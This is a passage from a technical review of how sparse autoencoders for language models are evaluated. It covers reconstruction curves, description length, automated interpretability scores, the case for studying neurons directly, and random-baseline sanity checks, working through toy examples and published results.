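In the experiment with 50 features, the correct dictionary does well at the right L0, so a defender of the curve could fairly reply that researchers should compare dictionaries there. But nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Comparing at the right L0 also doesn't help with absorption. In the animal example, the rival wins at an L0 of 0.5 and ties with the correct dictionary at 0.7, the correct value.

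Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 from the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents. They reason that mixed latents share components and so point in more similar directions. On artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at around 200. Most of the published SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100.

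This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence that 200 is the correct value. For Gemma, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average mainly to rule out clearly wrong values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their metrics. In *A is for Absorption*, the best latents for first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the later ones. There may be no single correct value, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

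In the animal example, the cosine score ranks the true dictionary above its rival because the true dictionary's latents have a cosine of 0 and the rival's have a cosine of 0.71. But this ranking is correct only because the network's real features are at right angles. If they had a cosine of 0.71, the ranking would be wrong.

### SAEBench and the Matryoshka case

These examples show that the curve can mislead. To test whether it does in practice, Karvonen and colleagues ran eight metrics on SAEBench's collection of over 200 SAEs. The collection includes TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, a Matryoshka design built on BatchTopK, and the original ReLU SAE. It also includes Gated SAEs, which determine whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, and P-anneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty changes during training.

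They trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE. The eight metrics were recovered loss, autointerp, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning. Unlearning measures how well setting latents to negative values removes a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming its other knowledge.

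On the widest SAEs for Gemma with an L0 below 100, the order on the curve from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank, but P-anneal and ReLU still did worse than the rest. The order was different on other metrics. P-anneal consistently had less absorption than Gated, even though its recovered loss was worse. ReLU, which was last on the curve, had the best sparse probing score when the probe used a single latent and the L0 was above 200.

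Matryoshka was the clearest exception. It came fifth of seven on the curve, but in the usual range of L0 it was best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, who introduced the design, compared it with plain BatchTopK at an L0 of 40:

| Gemma 2 2B, L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
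|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who looked only at explained variance would choose BatchTopK. But measured by recovered loss, BatchTopK and Matryoshka damage the language model's predictions about equally at higher L0.

Matryoshka's training loss explains the difference. It adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. In the animal example, suppose that the inner dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. If that latent does not fire on dogs, the inner dictionary has an average error of 0.4. If it fires on every animal, the error is 0.2, so absorption now carries a penalty. But the mixed latent along $2e_1 + e_2$ has an error of only 0.1, so the inner dictionary's error favors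 hedging.

Chanin and colleagues point out this trade-off in *Feature Hedging*. They reduced it by weighting each inner dictionary about three quarters as much as the next larger one. This improved sparse probing and TPP scores over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an SAE without nesting, but they don't expect any single weighting to remove both faults for all features.

Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved recovered loss and autointerp for every design. But absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues saw similar trends in Google's SAEs for Gemma, which have up to a million latents. A researcher who chose the width by reconstruction would therefore favor wider dictionaries, even though their absorption is worse.

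The evidence for Matryoshka has some weaknesses. The two papers share authors and baseline SAEs, so they do not confirm each other independently. Chanin's audit later advised against using SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led. The SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents concepts like professions less clearly. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range and separate the designs poorly. The absorption result is harder to dismiss, because the difference is large and the toy experiments predict it. But it covers only first letters, and Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka specifically to reduce absorption.

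The SAE that scores best on the sparsity-reconstruction curve can still contain near-duplicate latents. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a TopK SAE reached an explained variance of 0.76 at an L0 of about 32, higher than a rival design, while its most similar pair of latents had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. One pair is weak evidence about a whole dictionary, but reconstruction scores do not penalize such duplicates.

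### What can be said for the curve

Karvonen and colleagues want to keep the curve. They call it "necessary but not sufficient" because they think an SAE should at least reconstruct what the network computes. This is reasonable if it means that a dictionary with a large error has probably missed something. But the better dictionary doesn't always have the higher curve. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had nearly twice the error of the mixed one.

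Large differences on the curve may still be informative. ReLU SAEs came last on recovered loss and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Reconstruction scores also need no labels, cover the whole dictionary instead of the few latents that match a labelled concept, and distinguish similar SAEs more cleanly than any task score in Chanin's audit. They are useful for detecting a failed training run or a change that makes an SAE much worse at sparse reconstruction. They are much less useful for choosing between two good designs that differ by a couple of points of explained variance.

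### Description length

The curve also leaves researchers to decide how much reconstruction a given amount of sparsity is worth. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) offers a principled answer. Among the SAEs that reconstruct activations well enough, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits to send them to someone who has the decoder. The message for each activation lists the active latents and their strengths, which the recipient uses to rebuild it. The decoder has to be sent too, but only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible share of the total bits.

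If *D* is the number of latents and *B* the number of bits needed for each strength, the cost per activation is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because each active latent needs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it and *B* bits for its strength. The formula penalises width as well as L0. For a published SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, trained on GPT-2, it gives 1,405 bits per token with *B* = 7. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation numbers directly takes 5,376 bits.

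The SAE that memorises everything also scores badly under this formula. It has a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so L0 is 1, but identifying the active latent takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied *B* by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding the two. The correct total of about 2,006 bits is still higher than 1,405, so their conclusion holds.

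They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAEs with the lowest L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the data, and those with the highest L0 learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, though strokes are only what a person would expect the parts of a digit to be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method is hard to use because SAEs of the same width with different L0 values rarely have the same reconstruction error.

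Description length also corrects one error that sparsity makes. Suppose that "red" and "triangle" are independent and each occurs on 30 percent of inputs. An SAE can lower its L0 from 0.6 to 0.51 by adding a third latent for red triangles and silencing the other two on them. But reporting whether a latent with firing rate *p* is active takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

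bits. Coding each latent separately, and ignoring strengths because they never vary, the two original latents take 1.76 bits per input and the three latents take 1.92. The shorter description uses the two real features. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this depends on the correlation, and that when the two features occur together often enough, the extra latent saves bits.

It doesn't escape the animal example. The upper bound favours the rival, since both dictionaries have two latents and the rival has the lower L0. The more exact calculation gives the same answer if each latent is coded separately:

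| Dictionary | L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, best possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "animal" and "dog" | 0.7 | 1.72 | 1.49 |
| Rival: "animal except dog" and "dog" | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.49 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a similar case, with animals and birds, and propose a code suited to hierarchies. The code first records whether the general latent is active and, only if it is, whether the specific latent is active too. With this code, the true dictionary needs $H(0.5) + 0.5\,H(0.4) = 1.49$ bits, fewer than the rival's 1.60.

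But the comparison uses a better code for only one of the dictionaries. The rival's two latents never fire together, so its code can give the value of "dog" first and skip "animal" whenever a dog is present. This takes $H(0.2) + 0.8\,H(0.375)$ bits, which is also 1.49. The lengths must match, because the friend can work out from either set of latents exactly which of the three kinds of input occurred, and the best code for that information has the same length whatever the latents mean. The true dictionary can have a shorter description length only if the researcher allows codes that exploit hierarchies but not codes that exploit latents excluding each other, which amounts to assuming that the network's features are nested.

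## Interpretability scores

Sparsity, reconstruction and description length do not measure whether a person could understand a latent. Researchers usually assess this with the autointerp score, which they can compute for thousands of latents because it uses language models instead of human readers.

### The procedure

The steps below are standard, and the details come from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper that applied the method to SAEs.

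1. Pick latents at random from the dictionary.
2. Run a large amount of text through the network and record how strongly each latent fires on each token. The 2023 version used 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Show a language model some of the fragments on which the latent fires most strongly, and ask for a short description. In 2023, GPT-4 saw five of the top twenty.
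4. Give a second language model, the judge, only the description and some new texts, and score its predictions of where the latent fires. The dictionary's score is the average over the sampled latents.

Versions differ mainly in the fourth step. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023, the judge guesses the strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths. In detection, which SAEBench uses, the judge predicts only whether a passage makes the latent fire. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether every marked word fits the description. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example about American football positions, where marking "tight end" is right and marking "about" and "men" is wrong.

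### One latent, four scores

Suppose a latent fires strongly on texts about guide dogs and weakly on texts about white canes, wheelchair ramps and other aids. The describing model is given only the strongest examples and writes "dogs". A researcher then gives the judge 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't, and the judge predicts firing for those that mention a dog.

| Firing texts | Non-firing texts | Correct on firing | Correct on non-firing | Accuracy |
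|---|---|---|---|---|
| the strongest | random | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0.97 |
| all strengths | random | 30 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0.79 |
| the strongest | about other dogs | 48 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.51 |
| all strengths | about other dogs | 30 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.33 |

Every row uses the same latent and description. The first row resembles "top-random" scoring, the default in the 2023 procedure. Scoring on random texts alone would be better if the sample were large enough, but that procedure scored each latent on only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small would probably contain no strong firings of most latents.

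Scores also depend on the source of the texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored latents from one SAE on four collections of text and found mean simulation scores ranging from 0.567 to 0.705. Some of that variation may be real, since a latent can be easier to describe on web pages than on computer code.

### Descriptions that are too broad

The description in the first row is very bad, yet it gets a very good score of 0.97. Suppose the latent fires on one text in 1,000 and 2 percent of the other texts mention a dog. In 100,000 texts, the latent fires on 100, and the judge correctly predicts about 60 of those. The judge also predicts firing on about 2,000 texts about other dogs, so the latent fires on only 3 percent of the texts that seem to fit its description. A sample of 50 random non-firing texts can easily miss this, because 36 percent of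 such samples contain no mention of a dog.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Each description was scored on five passages where the neuron fired strongly and five random ones. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages include one only 0.5 percent of the time, so wrongly including "2001" in the description almost never lowers the score.

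The researchers then checked 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the examples that fit their descriptions, and only half of the examples that made them fire matched the descriptions. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

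Among these neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. All the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so this result is weaker evidence against the score than it would be over a wider range. Huang and colleagues also counted every value above zero as firing, so weak firings probably account for some of the errors.

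In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring formulas. They started with the correct concept labels for a neuron or latent and deleted half of them at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. Separately, they added wrong labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable formula should give a lower score in both cases. Five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the area under the precision–recall curve, and the Jaccard index. Even correlation failed when they computed it on top-random samples.

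The Jaccard index here is the number of texts that both fit the description and make the latent fire, divided by the number that do either. It works well in the guide-dog example. Suppose that with the better description, "guide dogs", the judge does equally well on the firing texts but makes only 10 false predictions in 100,000 texts. Top-random accuracy rises only from 0.97 to 0.98, while the Jaccard index rises from 0.03 to 0.55. The drawback is that the judge has to read a huge number of random texts to find enough of the rare mistakes. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say.

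### What a high score establishes

A high autointerp score shows that a judge given this description can predict when the latent fires on texts chosen in this way, but the latent may still miss some instances of the concept. For example, if absorption stops an "animal" latent from firing on dogs, the latent could still score well, because its failures are all among the non-firing texts and few of those mention dogs.

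A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the latent for anything. Huang and colleagues tested this for neurons by swapping their values between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron represents the year, copying its value from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons played the roles described. A single neuron among thousands in a layer may be too small a part of how the model stores a year. Its description could therefore be right about when it fires but useless for controlling the model.

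### Scores without descriptions

A low autointerp score is ambiguous as well. The latent may respond to unrelated things, or the describing model may have missed an obvious pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five short passages, four of which make the latent fire, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. All four firing passages come from the same tenth of the latent's range of strengths, so strong and weak firings can be scored separately.

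They did the human version themselves, on 56 latents from TopK SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65 percent overall and 78 percent on the strongest firings. It was above 80 percent for a third of the latents and below 30 percent for about one in seven.

The same latents show how well automatic scores agree with human ones:

| Automatic score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
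|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Example embedding replaces the judge with a small model that measures how similar passages are, which is fast but not very sensitive to the particular word that made the latent fire. The 0.50 for detection is worrying because researchers use that method widely. But the comparison favours intruder detection, since that was the task the humans did. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because there were only three to five questions per latent.

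Intruder detection can miss latents whose meaning changes with firing strength. Since each question uses firings of similar strength, a latent could mean guide dogs when it fires strongly and tax law when it fires weakly, and still get a perfect score. Paulo and Belrose looked for such changes by using five passages that all made the latent fire, one of them at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak firing among very strong ones 51 percent of the time. If each latent stood for one thing that is either present or absent, the figure should have been near 20 percent, the rate for guessing. Llama did no better than chance at finding a strong firing among weak ones. Differences of degree, as when a latent fires more strongly on angrier text, may explain some of the 51 percent result, but they would make both tasks equally easy.

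### Are neurons understandable after all?

Interpretability scores were a large part of the case for using SAEs instead of directly studying neurons, the hidden units of a network's MLP layers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 100 random SAE latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. Late in 2026, several groups argued that neurons had been underrated.

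Cammarata makes the boldest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent made no sense yet. Cammarata acknowledges how much these figures depend on the cut-off for weak firings and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which Cammarata treats as related offshoots. By that standard, guide dogs, white canes and wheelchair ramps also count as one job with offshoots. The standard is reasonable but much more generous than asking whether a short description predicts every firing, and a determined reader can find some connection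 between almost any two topics.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses stricter measurements. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. From these descriptions, a judge could predict whether a neuron fired in a passage with 95 percent accuracy when the comparison was random text, but the guide-dog example shows that a description that is far too broad can reach that level. The paper's causal test is more convincing. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and substituting values that the judge predicted from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This connects the description to something the network uses, at least for strong firings.

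Researchers disagree about whether strong firings are the ones that matter. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron firings, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that the very highest firings account for only a tiny share of a neuron's causal effect. Both may be right, since the top twenty passages in a corpus are a far smaller group than the top 8 percent of firings. If so, descriptions based on those passages could miss most of what a neuron does. Scale may also matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a replication across 23 models, reports that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to stay within the same loss limit. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so there are more neurons to interpret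 for each prediction.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it concerns what neurons add to the output.

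None of these numbers can be compared directly with an SAE's autointerp score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron by sign, kept only the strongest few on each token, and tested how easily a judge could distinguish the texts on which each neuron or transcoder latent fires. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest firings, but noticeably worse across the full range of strengths. So the choice between the first two rows of the guide-dog table can determine whether learned latents show any advantage.

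They also found that many of the transcoder's latents are near-copies of single neurons, and that in late layers these copies often account for more than half of all firings. But the other latents do add something. For 75.6 percent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the latent that best detected the phrase fired on it in the latent's strongest example, which almost never happened with neurons.

A similar test for SAEs would need latents and neurons from the same part of the network, with equally many active per token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* took its latents from the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, and its neurons from MLP layers. The same process would have to describe both kinds of unit, since an agent that runs experiments has a large advantage over a model that is shown only five passages. The test texts should cover all activation strengths and include near misses.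 The researchers would also have to decide what counts as one concept before reading the texts, and preferably use raters who don't know which units are neurons.

### Understanding as the goal

Some researchers would say there is no need to worry about the network's real features, because a dictionary is meant to help people understand. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language-model judges only to the extent that those judges agree with people. On this view, a latent is good if people can reliably recognise what it responds to, and there is no further truth to check. This seems right for sorting a large collection of documents by topic.

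The main objection to interpretability scores is that people usually want to understand the network, and a latent can be clear while telling them little about it. SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can still produce latents that score well. Similarly, an auditor might see that a latent described as "deception" never fires during a conversation. The clarity of that description doesn't help the auditor determine whether the model is being honest or the latent misses this kind of deception.

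If real understanding includes being able to predict what the network will do, as a defender could say, then a description can be clear to everyone and still be wrong, so the score needs a standard outside people's judgement. Paulo and Belrose tried such a standard in earlier work. They replaced the true values of a model's latents with values that a language model had predicted from descriptions, then tested whether the model still worked nearly as well. They describe the results as mostly negative.

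## Random baselines as a test of the scores

Researchers can test a score without ground truth by using a negative control, which means applying the score where there is nothing to find. If a dictionary that can't have learned a network's features scores as well as a trained one, a high score is no evidence that training found those features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience control in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain as predicting the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

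Researchers can build a random baseline for SAEs by randomising either the network or parts of the SAE. An SAE trained on a network with random weights can fit the activations freely, but the network has learned nothing for it to find. An SAE with random parts is applied to a trained network, but its random parts limit how well it can describe that network.

Statisticians use a similar control to choose the number of clusters. *Estimating the Number of Clusters in a Data Set via the Gap Statistic* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) compares the logarithm of a partition's loss with its average on random data spread evenly over the same range. For the points 0, 1, 10 and 11, going from one cluster to two divides the *k*-means loss by 101, and going from two to three divides it by 2. For four evenly spaced points, a simplified stand-in for the random data, the same steps divide the loss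 by 5 and by 2. The method stops at two clusters because the second reduces the loss far more than it would on data without clusters, while the third reduces it by the same factor in both cases.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They also fed noise to the trained model by giving each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

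They then computed fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random-weight versions overlapped, while those of the noise version stayed near chance. On reconstruction measures such as explained variance, the trained and random-weight versions were also closer to each other than to the noise version. The gap in autointerp scores between trained and random weights was widest in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew.

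Autointerp scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and only four latents active at a time. These SAEs had clearly worse reconstructions than the normal SAEs but similar autointerp scores.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they calculated the entropy of each latent's firing across tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. With random weights it stayed low, because many latents responded to one word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". High entropy isn't a sign of quality by itself, since the noise version had high entropy in every layer. But only the trained models had latents that both fired on many different tokens and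 had descriptions that predicted their firing.

A defender of the scores could reply that SAEs describe random networks correctly. Random weights scramble a token's embedding, but they don't erase it. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sparse sum of new directions with the same weights. Language models also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks with such steps still seemed to preserve this structure, and sometimes to sharpen it. The noise version supports the reply too. It keeps the trained weights and removes only the fixed link between a token and its embedding, and that is enough to reduce autointerp to near chance.

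This reply seems right, but it defends only a modest claim. The high autointerp score of a latent for "trainers" in a random network is accurate, because a short description predicts when the latent fires. But the score can't show that the network has learned anything, since a network that has learned nothing produces similar scores.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter explained the similar scores by noting that single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe. Commenters also noted that Anthropic had run this control in 2023 on a one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, Anthropic's researchers found many single-token latents and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts, and they concluded that training had created a richer structure. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this,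 but they object that an average autointerp score doesn't show the difference.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and restricted the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
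- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The latents' directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160:

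| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For JumpReLU SAEs, explained variance was 0.85 for the fully trained version, 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder.

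Autointerp was measured only once, on 200 latents per SAE, using a test where guessing scores 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing (measured by RAVEL), but no single baseline matches them on all three. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on one-latent probing, close to the trained SAE's 0.72, but only 0.55 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on RAVEL but scores 0.66 on probing. Using a different baseline for each score is legitimate, since one good control is enough to discredit a score, but having several baselines to choose from makes a lucky match more likely.

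Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. The trained SAE's one-latent probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across the three runs, about as large as its lead over the frozen decoder. For another SAE on the same layer, Chanin found that two single measurements of this score had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. For autointerp, the threshold was 0.016, only slightly below the gap of 0.02 between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs.

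Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across both models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

Another problem with RAVEL is that an edit with no effect should score about 0.5. It fails to change the intended fact but leaves all the others alone, so it gets a low cause score and a high isolation score, and RAVEL averages the two. For example, one frozen-decoder SAE for Llama failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

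The trained SAEs for Llama and for a later layer of Gemma all scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The baselines scored about as well mainly because these trained SAEs could hardly edit facts either. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative. If 0.5 is the score for doing nothing, the frozen decoder baseline achieves about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over that score, and the frozen encoder baseline nearly two thirds.

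### How random are these baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on explained variance, autointerp and RAVEL, but it is not a random dictionary. Suppose a latent starts in the direction $w_0$, and the network has a feature *u* at right angles to it. The constraint allows the latent to move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Chance produces nothing like this. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. A cosine of 0.6 is also far more than a latent needs to be useful. The absorbing "short" latent, for example, strongly affected the model with a cosine of just 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction.

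Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have found the features. They calculate that the probability that any latent could reach a given feature is less than 10<sup>−315</sup>. The calculation is correct for an exact match, but it leaves out partial matches, which the constraint allows for every latent.

Freezing or soft-freezing the decoder doesn't restrict the encoder, so the latents can still learn when to fire. Autointerp and sparse probing depend only on the latents' firing, not on their decoder directions. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor control for these scores, and the frozen encoder is a better one. The trained SAE scores clearly higher than the frozen encoder on autointerp and 0.08 higher on one-latent probing. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues reasonably attribute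 such scores to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of random latents, some will happen to fire more on French text or on a certain profession.

Even the frozen decoder in the table contains some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to vary most where real activations do. When the directions were drawn uniformly, its explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

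They also tested stricter limits on the soft-frozen decoder. Their results become more informative alongside those for a fully frozen decoder and an unrestricted one, all starting from evenly drawn directions:

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest cosine with a feature at right angles to start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
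| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and RAVEL change between limits of 0.8 and 0.95. But RAVEL changes most between a frozen decoder and one that can move slightly, rising from 0.56 to 0.68, while explained variance rises from 0.43 to 0.69. Both scores therefore respond to what the decoder learns. One-latent probing doesn't improve until the limit is removed.

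Small movements might have such a large effect because many latents can move towards the same feature. Suppose ten latents each have a component of 0.31 along a feature and otherwise point in unrelated directions. If all ten fire with strength 1, their components along the feature add up to 3.1, while their other components partly cancel and combine to a length of about 3.0. With enough latents, a dictionary could represent a feature quite accurately even though no single latent matches it. Korznikov and colleagues suspect something similar, and point out that it would be a problem for the usual applications of SAEs, in which researchers label and adjust one latent at a time.

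These experiments are therefore weaker evidence against the scores than the paper's conclusion suggests. They do show that a RAVEL or autointerp score can be high even when the latents are far from any feature's exact direction. The paper also reports a separate experiment that doesn't depend on these baselines. In it, most SAE designs reconstructed artificial activations well but missed most of the planted features.

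### What a control can prove

When a score fails a fair control, researchers can no longer attribute a high value to whatever the control left out, but the finding behind the score may still be real. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE with 32,768 latents to detect whether a model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The fine-tuned model stood out from ordinary variation between training runs by 15.9 standard deviations. An encoder with random directions and the same sparsity detected the difference equally well, at 16.4. The paper accepts that the result is no evidence about the SAE's features, but points out that the detector still works and now takes less compute, because it doesn't need a trained SAE.

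That control used a single random dictionary, as the paper acknowledges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a formal test that compares the real result with results from *B* random versions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so it takes at least 20 versions to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also describes beating a randomised network as a low bar.

Passing a random-baseline control shows only that a score responds to something that changes with training. That something may not be feature quality, and the score may still be unable to rank two trained dictionaries. For example, the trained SAE had higher explained variance than the frozen baselines in every comparison, but explained variance can also be higher for a dictionary that mixes features than for the correct one.

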